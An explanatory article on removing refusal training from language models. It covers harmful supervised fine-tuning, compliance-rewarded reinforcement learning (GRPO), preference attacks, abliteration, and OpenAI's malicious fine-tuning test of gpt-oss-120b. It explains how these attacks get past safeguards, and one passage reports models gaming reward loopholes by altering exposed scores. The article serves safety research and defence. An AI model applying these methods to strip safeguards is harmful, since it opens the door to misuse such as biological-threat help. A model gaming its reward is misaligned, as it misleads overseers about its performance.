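# Reinforcement-learning attacks that remove refusals without harmful example answers

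## Refusal training and how fine-tuning undoes it

Companies train the language models they release as assistants to refuse requests that appear harmful, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. Further training can remove this refusal behaviour. The older method trains the model to imitate harmful answers to harmful requests. Since 2025, several research groups have removed refusals without supplying any such answers. They give the model only the requests, let it respond in its own words, score each response for how fully it complies, and reinforce the responses that score well.

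### How a model learns to refuse

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text, and it acquires most of its knowledge of subjects like chemistry and programming at this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not consistently refuse requests. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, so that it follows instructions but declines some of them.

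Refusal training usually takes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on requests paired with the responses they want, including refusals, which makes those responses more probable. The second stage uses judgements of which responses are better, either to reward the model's own responses with a score (reinforcement learning) or to train the model to favour one response over the other in supplied pairs (preference training). *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls safety tuning with pairs of harmless and harmful responses a ubiquitous step in deploying frontier models.

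*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025. In the supervised stage, a reasoning model receives each request along with the written safety policy and produces its reasoning and an answer. A judge model, meaning a language model that scores responses, filters out the unsafe answers. The developers then train on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the request, so that the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it. In the reinforcement stage, the model samples responses, and each gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, *h* × *s*, so a clearly unsafe response earns nothing however helpful it is. OpenAI rewarded its earlier model o3 for refusing correctly, but GPT-5 can also earn reward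 with a partial, high-level answer, so checking whether a response contains an apology is now a poorer test of safety.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, regard safety mechanisms as fragile because they are added to models that already have broad capabilities. The most direct evidence is from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful requests to the base versions of two small models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, which answered harmfully 68.6% and 85.4% of the time. When the researchers forced every response to open with a few words of refusal, the most effective opening reduced those rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had no safety training, but their training text contained many refusals, so they could continue one that had been started for them.

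Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by changing only how a response begins, and Qi and colleagues found that it largely did. When they compared safety-trained models with their base versions token by token on harmful answers, the two differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. They suggest this happens because people don't write training examples in which a refusal starts halfway through a harmful answer, and because a model that always opens with an apology during reinforcement learning almost never produces a harmful beginning for which it could lose reward. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) makes the same diagnosis of most current safety methods. However, Qi and colleagues' measurements come from older 7-billion-parameter models and don't cover models that reason through a policy before they answer.

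### Harmful SFT

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed how little fine-tuning it takes to undo this training. The researchers, from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford, fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. One was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters and change them. The other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid service. They tested both models on 330 new requests in 11 categories that the developers' usage policies forbid, and counted the responses that a judge model gave the worst possible score.

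| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples for the safety training it undid. Ten examples can't have taught either model the subject matter of 330 unrelated requests. The models must already have had that knowledge, and the examples changed whether the models would use it to answer.

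Harmful SFT is the name for this method. Its objective is the ordinary one of imitation. For a request *x* and a target answer *y\** the training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each token of the target, given the request and the tokens before it. The loss is large where the model finds the target surprising, and for a model that expects to apologise that means the opening words. In their later study Qi and colleagues followed Llama-2-7B-Chat through such a run and found the largest changes there. The share of harmful responses went from 1.5% to 76.4% after four updates of the weights and to 87.9% after six.

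Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even without harmful content. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the two models on Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions and answers, and the rate of worst-scoring responses rose to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% for Llama-2. These effects were much weaker than those of the deliberate attack. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) suggests that refusal erodes because of the direction of the change, from initial restraint towards ordinary answering, rather than the content of the instructions. If that is right, the harmful answers in harmful SFT contribute less to the loss of refusals than they seem to.

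Still, the method needs harmful example answers, and somebody has to produce them. The 2023 experiment drew on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic of recorded attempts to elicit harmful output, and the researchers checked each example by hand. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey since updated, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) list eight public datasets used in this research, five of which include harmful answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *HarmRLVR* that an attacker otherwise has to write the answers or get them from a model that has already lost its refusals. The requirement is hardest to meet when a correct answer takes expertise, because whoever assembles the data must have that expertise or find a model that does.

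### Harmful RL and its neighbours

Harmful reinforcement learning, or harmful RL, trains on harmful requests alone, without an example answer *y\**. The model samples several responses to each request, called rollouts, and a judge model gives each one a compliance reward, a score that is higher the more fully the response carries out the request. Training then makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The method therefore requires only a way to tell more compliant responses from less compliant ones, and no one needs to have a good answer beforehand.

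The terminology is unsettled. *Token Buncher* (2025), a defence paper, uses the terms Harmful-RL and Harmful-SFT. Liu and colleagues, like Kabir and Tiganj, use RLVR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That term usually refers to rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct. In these attacks a language model assigns the score, so the reward is not verified in that sense.

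Several other methods also weaken refusal, and they differ in what the attacker has to supply.

| Method | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | What does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful SFT | yes | yes | imitation of the answers |
| Harmful RL | yes | no | scores on the model's own responses |
| Preference training, harmful pairs | yes | yes | ranking a harmful answer above a refusal |
| Preference training, harmless pairs | no | no | ranking a helpful answer above a refusal |
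| Abliteration | yes | no | a direct edit of the weights |
| Prompt jailbreak | yes | no | the wording of the request |

Preference training is the method closest to harmful RL, and some authors classify it as reinforcement learning. It usually uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. When the preferred response is a harmful answer, someone has to supply that answer, as in SFT, so training on such pairs is not harmful RL in the strict sense. Liu and colleagues ran DPO on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same harmful answers they had used for SFT. DPO succeeded on 42% of test requests, compared with 84% for SFT, and the DPO-trained model tended to repeat the request instead of answering it.

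Training a model to prefer answers over refusals can make it comply with harmful requests even when all the training examples are harmless. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) used ten everyday questions, each with a helpful answer preferred over a refusal. After this training, GPT-4o answered 59% of harmful test requests and GPT-4.1 answered 70%. The group then trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless prompts it had wrongly refused, as a well-meaning developer might. Needless refusals fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 11% to 87%. This isn't harmful RL either, because the pairs contain no harmful requests and nothing scores the model's attempts at them.

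Abliteration removes refusals without training the model on any answers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the internal activations of 13 open-weight chat models as they read harmful and harmless instructions. Activations are long lists of numbers, so the difference between the averages for the two kinds of instruction is a direction in a space of many dimensions. Erasing that direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. Abliteration makes the erasure permanent by changing the weights so that no layer's output has a component along that direction. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that this takes less computation than fine-tuning and does less damage to the quality of open-ended answers. Researchers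 dispute whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal, and Kabir and Tiganj cite later work that finds several.

Prompt jailbreaks change the text of a request and leave the model's weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues tried four well-known jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which succeeded on between 19% and 70% of requests. Many prompt jailbreaks have to be tailored to each request, whereas a model whose weights have been altered to remove refusals will comply with any request its owner types.

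### Who can do this

Attacks on the weights arise in two settings. With an open-weight model, the attacker has a copy and controls all of the training, including the data, algorithm and reward, and the developer can neither see nor stop it. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider keeps the weights. Customers upload data, and the provider trains a private version of its model for them to use. Huang and colleagues assume that in this setting the provider controls the training procedure and may filter uploads, and they report that OpenAI and Google began screening uploads for harmful content. Unlike harmful SFT, harmful RL gives such a filter no example answers to check. But it requires a service that offers reinforcement learning with a reward the customer chooses, and the provider may inspect that reward too.

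### Measuring success

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, as judged by the benchmark's evaluator. The requests come from fixed collections such as AdvBench or HEx-PHI, which the Princeton group built in 2023. Early evaluators searched responses for phrases like "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues note that this catches stock refusals but doesn't show whether the other responses are harmful or even coherent, so they added a second score from a classifier trained to recognise harmful content. Most later papers use a judge model, which often scores harmfulness from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

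ASR depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. Liu and colleagues count only responses that score 5, while Yoon and colleagues have their judge label each response harmful or not, so an ASR of 80% can mean different things in different papers. ASR also depends on test conditions. In experiments by Arditi and colleagues, abliterated Llama-2 models scored between 4% and 23% under a benchmark's standard conditions and above 60% under others. A mean of 3 on the five-point scale could come from a model that refuses half the time and complies fully the other half, or from one that always gives a vague answer. *Safety Offset Learning* therefore reports the whole spread of scores.

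A model can also lose much of its competence along with its refusals, so careful studies run ordinary capability tests as well as harmfulness tests. Kabir and Tiganj used several methods to bring Llama-3.1-8B close to the top of the harmfulness scale, and abliteration and harmful SFT produced about equal scores. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the original model scored 71.7%, the abliterated model 72.0% and the model trained with harmful SFT 49.5%.

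None of this shows that a harmful answer is correct or usable. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) adds a second, finer-grained judge for fine-tuned models because some of their responses are structured like harmful content but contain no actionable information. Kabir and Tiganj found that responses from models trained by harmful RL included claims of completing actions the models had no means of performing, and made-up facts about things that don't exist. A judge that rewards willing, detailed replies may score such answers highly. Yoon and colleagues report that their judge agreed with two human annotators more closely than the annotators agreed with each other, but agreement that a response is harmful doesn't show that its instructions would work. The stricter measure is verified harmful success, the share of requests whose answers are both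 compliant and checked to be valid. It takes much more work, because someone has to know the right answer or try out the one given.

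## How a reward takes the place of harmful examples

Harmful RL needs no example answers because its reward comes from a judge model that can tell a full answer from a refusal. The rest of the method is the same reinforcement learning that developers use to train models in mathematics and to make them safer.

### One training round

In each round, the model samples a group of responses to a harmful request and the judge scores them. The algorithm then compares the scores within the group and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The adjusted model generates the responses for the next round. Researchers call this on-policy training, where the "policy" is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses.

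The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. Some older methods train a second model to estimate what score to expect. GRPO takes the group's own average as the expectation, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. If the *G* responses in a group have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response *i* is

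$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where sd is the standard deviation. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. GRPO also limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and it usually includes a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution of responses.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compare this kind of training with SFT. In slightly simplified notation, the reinforcement-learning loss is

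$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Like the SFT loss, the reinforcement-learning loss contains the log-probability of a response *y* to a request *x*. In SFT, the response comes from a dataset and training always raises its probability, so the model moves towards the dataset's answers, including their style and mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the response, and the advantage determines whether the update raises or lowers its probability. The model therefore moves towards whichever of its own responses scored best, without a reference answer.

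### The first compliant response

Take a model that nearly always refuses and a judge that gives 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal. Suppose one response in a group of eight complies. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the compliant response has an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the seven refusals about −0.38. (These figures divide by the group size in the standard deviation, as Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) do in *SafeGRPO*. Dividing by seven instead of eight would make them slightly smaller.)

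Advantages within a group sum to zero, so the single compliant response weighs as much as all the refusals together. It gets that weight because it is rare. If four responses complied and four refused, each compliant response would get +1 and each refusal −1. If seven complied, the lone refusal would get −2.65.

If all eight responses refuse, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing about compliance from that group, however often it refuses. The same happens when all eight comply equally well. Chen, Zhang and colleagues give the probability that a group contains both kinds of response. Where *p* is the chance that a single response complies, it is

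$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

If the model has a 2% chance of complying with a request, about 15% of groups of eight responses contain at least one compliant response. With a 0.1% chance, fewer than 1% of groups do. With a 10% chance, 57% do, so early progress makes further progress faster. The model may sometimes answer one request and practically never another, but the same weights produce its responses to both, so what it learns from the first can make it more likely to comply with the second.

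The attack amplifies residual compliance, the small probability of answering that remains after refusal training. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) locates this harmful behaviour in the "long tail" of a safety-trained model's output distribution, where extensive sampling can find it. If a model had no residual compliance, a compliance reward would have nothing to reinforce, and some defences try to approach that condition by reducing the entropy, or variety, of the model's samples.

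### How far the reward moves the model

The KL penalty gives a way to calculate where this process would end. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. With a penalty of weight β, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big),$$

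where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. The best possible distribution has a simple form, which Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) give in *Retaining by Doing*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for *r*. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

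$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the model matches $\pi^*$.

Suppose a model complies with a request 1% of the time, compliance earns a reward of 1, refusal earns 0, and β is 0.2. The formula multiplies the probability of compliance by $e^5$, about 148, and leaves the probability of refusal unchanged. The new proportions are 1.48 to 0.99, so compliance rises to about 60%. The penalty for moving away from the original model keeps it from rising further. The objective is about 0.18 at 60% compliance, 0.08 at 100%, where the penalty cancels most of the reward, and 0.01 if compliance stays at 1%.

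The same arithmetic for other starting points shows how much depends on residual compliance.

| Compliance before training | Groups of eight with at least one compliant response | Compliance at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 1% | 8% | 60% |
| 2% | 15% | 75% |
| 10% | 57% | 94% |

Reinforcement learning multiplies the probabilities of compliant responses with equal rewards by the same factor. If the model was three times as likely to give one such answer as another before training, it still is afterwards. An answer that requires knowledge the model lacks starts with a negligible probability and generally still has one after training. At these settings, a response with a probability of 0.0001% would rise to about 0.015%. In this sense, reinforcement learning reweights what the model could already say. The ten-example result for harmful SFT also suggests this.

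However, the formula describes an ideal end point. A real run stops before reaching it and can reinforce only the responses it samples. It also changes weights that many requests share, whereas the formula treats each request separately. The 60% therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the result of any particular attack.

### Why the rest of the model changes less

An attacker wants a model that stops refusing but keeps its chemistry knowledge and coding ability. Research on forgetting suggests why on-policy training might produce such a model. None of this research was aimed at removing refusals, so applying it to harmful RL is an extrapolation.

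Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. They did this dozens of times with SFT and with GRPO, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. On six tests of unrelated abilities, the GRPO models scored nearly as well as before, while the SFT models' scores had fallen. A robot-control model showed the same pattern. The reward in these runs depended only on whether the answer was right, and the researchers left out the KL penalty, so that penalty can't explain the result.

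Of the predictors they tested, the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting best. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. The image task was to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any label of the right parity counted as correct. Many different ways of answering were therefore perfect, and the researchers could calculate which was closest to the original model. When they used SFT to teach exactly that one, the model forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. SFT therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but it usually moves the model further because its training answers come from a source other than the model.

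GRPO differs from SFT in that it trains on the model's own responses and also pushes down the bad ones. To separate these two effects, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that reinforced the model's correct responses and ignored its incorrect ones. It caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that pushed down bad responses written by another model caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT, which indicates that the difference came from the source of the responses. Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. In a simplified setting, on-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the perfect-scoring model closest to the starting one in KL divergence. For a single request, if the model can represent every distribution, this means discarding all the responses that score zero and keeping the others in their original proportions to one another.

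Chen, Razin and colleagues, at Princeton, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general-knowledge test, SFT on a larger model's answers raised its score on that test by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5. GRPO raised the test score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks. Those tasks included two safety datasets, but the paper's main results report them only as part of an average. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their runs, which again suggests that the on-policy data prevented the losses.

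The two groups disagree about how well KL divergence explains forgetting. The Princeton researchers found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. They also found that the correct answers used for training had to be refreshed as the model changed, because training on answers sampled once from the original model wasn't enough. In a simulation, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

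Applied to refusal, these findings suggest that harmful RL should damage general ability less than harmful SFT does, because RL moves the model towards answers it already gives occasionally. Direct measurements of capability loss in attacked models are a better test of this than extrapolation. The findings also imply that a model trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks should keep its refusals.

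### What the reward has to measure

Reinforcement learning favours whatever the judge scores highly, which may differ from what the reward's designer wanted. If the judge checked only that a response wasn't a refusal, a cheerful opening followed by anything would get the top score. If it scored how harmful a response sounded, the model could learn to produce menacing nonsense, or to describe a harmful act enthusiastically without addressing the request. Training would then raise the score but leave the attacker with a useless model. A compliance reward therefore has to measure both whether the model went along with the request and how well its response answers it.

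*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* offers evidence that models find such gaps. Its four training environments each had a loophole in the rules or scoring, and the models often learned to exploit it without being told to. Some copied text to do better on an automatic metric, some overstated their confidence in their answers, and some altered a score left exposed in the environment. Ordinary performance sometimes held steady or improved at the same time, so someone tracking only that would have missed the exploitation.

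Safety training has the opposite problem, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Developers therefore reward safety and helpfulness together, as OpenAI does for GPT-5. *Self-ReSET* (2026), a paper on the safety of reasoning models, describes a reward that a response earns only if it is both safe and helpful. A compliance reward also combines two criteria, but reverses the safety one.

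Even a joint reward pushes the model toward convincing answers, because the judge may be unable to determine whether an answer works. This could help explain the invented facts that Kabir and Tiganj found, and is a reason to distrust an attack's own reward as a measure of its success.

### The same algorithm in safety training

GRPO can strengthen either compliance or refusal, depending on which the judge scores higher. Researchers also use it to strengthen refusal.

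To test this, Liu and colleagues took the 64 harmful requests from their attack and reversed the reward, so that refusals scored highest. On a DeepSeek-R1 model that they describe as unaligned, this cut the attack success rate from 29.05% to 0.36%, while accuracy on their capability tests fell only from 74.33% to 73.73%.

The reversal did not repair a model that had already been attacked. Llama-3 still answered 96.48% of harmful requests, compared with 96.86% before the reversal, and its accuracy fell from 80.93% to 52.90%. A shortage of refusals may be part of the reason, because a model learns as little from a group of eight equally compliant responses as from a group of eight refusals. But it can't be the whole reason, because the original attack started from a model that mostly refused and succeeded despite a shortage of compliant responses.

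Chen, Zhang and colleagues found the same shortage when they used GRPO to make four reasoning models safer. In half of the groups of eight responses, every response was unsafe, which left the algorithm with no direction in which to update the model. Plain GRPO gave uneven results.

| Model | Harmful responses on HarmBench, before | After | Refusals of harmless requests, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
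| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% | 32.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 27.7% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0% | 31.9% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% | 18.8% | 0.4% | 25.6% |

Harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, fell for all four models, but the last model achieved the largest fall partly by refusing a quarter of the harmless requests in another test. The average over three harmfulness tests and the over-refusal test improved for three models and worsened for Qwen3-4B, which did much worse than before on one of the harmfulness tests. To remedy this, the researchers in effect added SFT to GRPO by supplying a safe example answer for harmful requests, which the model could imitate when its own samples offered no contrast for GRPO to use. Together with other changes, including separate rewards for harmful and harmless requests,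 this reduced the average error to between 1.7% and 16.3%.

A reward that also covers harmless requests can avoid some of the excess refusal. Rong and colleagues trained models that read both images and text, using about 3,000 image-and-text pairs labelled safe or unsafe. They rewarded the models for refusing the unsafe requests and helping with the safe ones, but only when the models also judged the request correctly in their reasoning. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average safety score on three jailbreak tests rose from 90.6% to 99.2%, while refusals on a test of oversensitivity fell from 27.0% to 24.3%. Training the same model on VLGuard, a dataset designed for supervised fine-tuning, raised those refusals to 98.3%.

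### When the reward has nothing to do with safety

Ordinary RLVR trains models to solve mathematics problems or write working code, using rewards that a program can check. It has no safety objective. If on-policy training mostly preserves behavior that the reward doesn't measure, models should still refuse harmful requests after RLVR.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), most of them at Amazon Web Services, tested this in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They compared six Qwen2.5 models trained by RLVR on mathematics or code with the same models before that training. Some of the six were public releases, and the researchers trained the others themselves. They made the same comparison for two public reasoning models trained by SFT, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B. Each model answered 1,418 harmful requests from five collections. One automatic evaluator scored the answers for harmfulness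 from 0 to 4, and another classified each as harmful or not.

| Training | Change in harmfulness score (0 to 4) | Change in share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | −0.02 | −3.2 percentage points |
| SFT | +0.83 | +24.8 percentage points |

The researchers conclude that RLVR can improve reasoning while maintaining or even improving safety. They found only slight differences between two reinforcement-learning algorithms, between models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and between mathematics and code.

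They also offer a theory, and it covers harmful RL just as well. Write *s* for the safety of a response, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and *w* for the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ by which the reward multiplies its probability. At the KL-regularised optimum, the change in average safety is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

with the covariance and the mean on the right taken over the starting model's responses. If safety and reward are unrelated, as they plausibly are for a sum, the covariance is zero and safety stays where it was. A compliance reward makes them as closely opposed as they can be. In the earlier example with 1% initial compliance, the formula gives a change of −0.59, so the safe share of responses falls from 99% to 40%. Cho and colleagues prove as well that the change has an upper limit even in the worst case. For this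 example the limit works out at about 5.9. A proportion can't change by more than 1, so the guarantee is empty in the case of a deliberate attack.

The theory also leaves out the most likely way for ordinary training to weaken refusals, which is through shared weights. Its proof finds the best distribution separately for each request, so under its assumptions training on arithmetic can't affect the answer to a question about explosives. In a real model, the same weights produce both answers, and Qi and colleagues had already shown that SFT on harmless instruction data can weaken refusals. Experiments are needed to find out whether RLVR avoids this.

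The individual results are less reassuring than the averages. Three of the six comparisons start from models without general instruction tuning, which had little refusal behaviour to lose. Two of these start from the same mathematics model, which gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the 1,000 requests in BeaverTails, the largest collection, before any RLVR. Large falls in both comparisons pull the overall average down. In the other four comparisons, the share of harmful answers to BeaverTails rose, though three of the rises were small. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with safety training, the share rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, well beyond the reported margins of error, although it hardly changed on the four smaller collections.

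That 32-billion-parameter model is also the only one that allows a comparison of RLVR with SFT from the same starting point. The SFT models did worse on BeaverTails, with 27.5% and 50.3% harmful answers, but they had also learned far more. Cho and colleagues report that on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the original model scored 13.3%, the RLVR model 16.7%, and the SFT models 60.0% and 53.3%. Other developers trained the SFT models on different data. RLVR may have preserved more of the refusals partly because it changed the model so little in other ways. A fair comparison would use models that had learned the same amount, as the MIT researchers did in their study of forgetting.

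Cho and colleagues cite contrary evidence that guardrails can erode under reinforcement learning, alone or combined with SFT. It comes from a security assessment of DeepSeek and other reasoning models by Kassianik and Karbasi of Cisco, and from *Safety Tax*, a 2025 study by Huang and others. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, lists side effects of this kind of training that include a reduced tendency to abstain from answering, and longer reasoning that gives unsafe or private content more places to appear. On the present evidence, a reward for correct sums weakens refusals far less than a reward for compliance, but a developer who uses it to train a safety-tuned model still has reason to retest the model's refusals.

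## OpenAI's worst-case test of its open-weight models

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, named for their approximate size in billions of parameters. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers used harmful RL on the larger model to find out what a well-equipped attacker could get from it. (Academic researchers later attacked the smaller one.) *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

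Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated the risk of misuse by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can change. They propose that developers attack the model themselves and measure the result, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI set out to produce a version of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused, and to raise its performance in biology and cybersecurity as far as possible. A model's willingness to help with something dangerous and its ability to do so are separate risks. Training that removes refusals makes a model dangerous if it already has the ability, but leaves a model that lacks it about as limited as before.

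The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. Few attackers have a system as good, so if OpenAI couldn't reach a dangerous level of capability this way, most attackers probably couldn't either.

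### Removing the refusals

The released gpt-oss-120b's refusals were fairly robust. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), judge models found no unsafe content in 96.7% to 100% of its responses to a standard set of requests for forbidden content, depending on the category. The range was 97.9% to 99.3% when the requests included a known jailbreak, and 69.2% to 96.7% on a harder set of long, realistic conversations.

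To remove the refusals, the researchers added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying. Wallace and colleagues report that refusal rates fell to near 0% and that the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had already used this procedure to make "helpful-only" versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent, which it launched in July 2025.

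OpenAI published only an outline of the method and kept the modified weights private, so outsiders can't test that version. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release, which supports the broader claim that the model's refusals are easy to remove. Abliteration involves no compliance reward, so these versions are little evidence about harmful RL in particular.

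### How much capability the attack yielded

OpenAI judged the results against the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without the model. The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but the researchers left that out of the attack because they considered the model far from High in that area and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

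The main point of comparison was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. For biology, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3, so that refusals wouldn't lower its scores. They compared it with gpt-oss-120b after the attack had both removed that model's refusals and trained it further in biology.

| Biology test | Expert baseline | Attacked gpt-oss-120b against experts | Against o3 |
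|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological risk | about 20% | above | below |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | not above | one point above |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published laboratory protocols) | 54% | below | below |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | below | below |

The 80% baseline is the score of the experts' most common answers taken together, while the last two figures are the scores of an expert at the 80th percentile. The paper and the model card differ by one point on the tacit-knowledge test, where OpenAI lists o3 as the best performer. This may be because the paper's experiments used a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and the card's used the released one.

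The effect of removing refusals is clearest on the long-form test. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the attacked model scored above the expert baseline. Some of that rise came from the additional biology training, but according to the model card, all the helpful-only variants could put together information across the full range of the test. Much of the capability was therefore already in the released model. The other three tests largely replace dangerous questions with harmless ones, which the released model seldom refused, so removing its refusals could add little to its scores.

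Refusals made no difference to the cybersecurity results, because the original model never refused the test problems. Wallace and colleagues found that further training raised its score on professional-level challenges by an amount within the margin of error. According to the card, the result was 3 percentage points below o3's. In simulations of complete operations against a network, every model scored zero without hints. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning and other ways of improving the model's performance, none of which added more than four points. They attribute most failures to general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. The model had already had extensive training in such tasks, so it isn't surprising that more training on cybersecurity did little.

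FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, uses the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model's safety-trained and helpful-only versions. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap was large on the long-form biology questions and absent in cybersecurity. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that the gap often widens as models get larger, using Meta's Llama-3 family as the example. A developer who finds that an attack elicits little dangerous capability from one model therefore can't assume the same for its successor.

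OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss knew by filtering hazardous biological material out of the pre-training text and cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. To see whether this had worked, the researchers removed the refusals of o4-mini, a closed model trained without these cuts, and compared it with gpt-oss on biology. The two performed about equally well, so the cuts had no substantial effect on the scores. Wallace and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because an attacker who put the missing data back might not gain much. They didn't test that, and they list additional pre-training among the things that could have produced a stronger model.

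### Other open-weight models and the release decision

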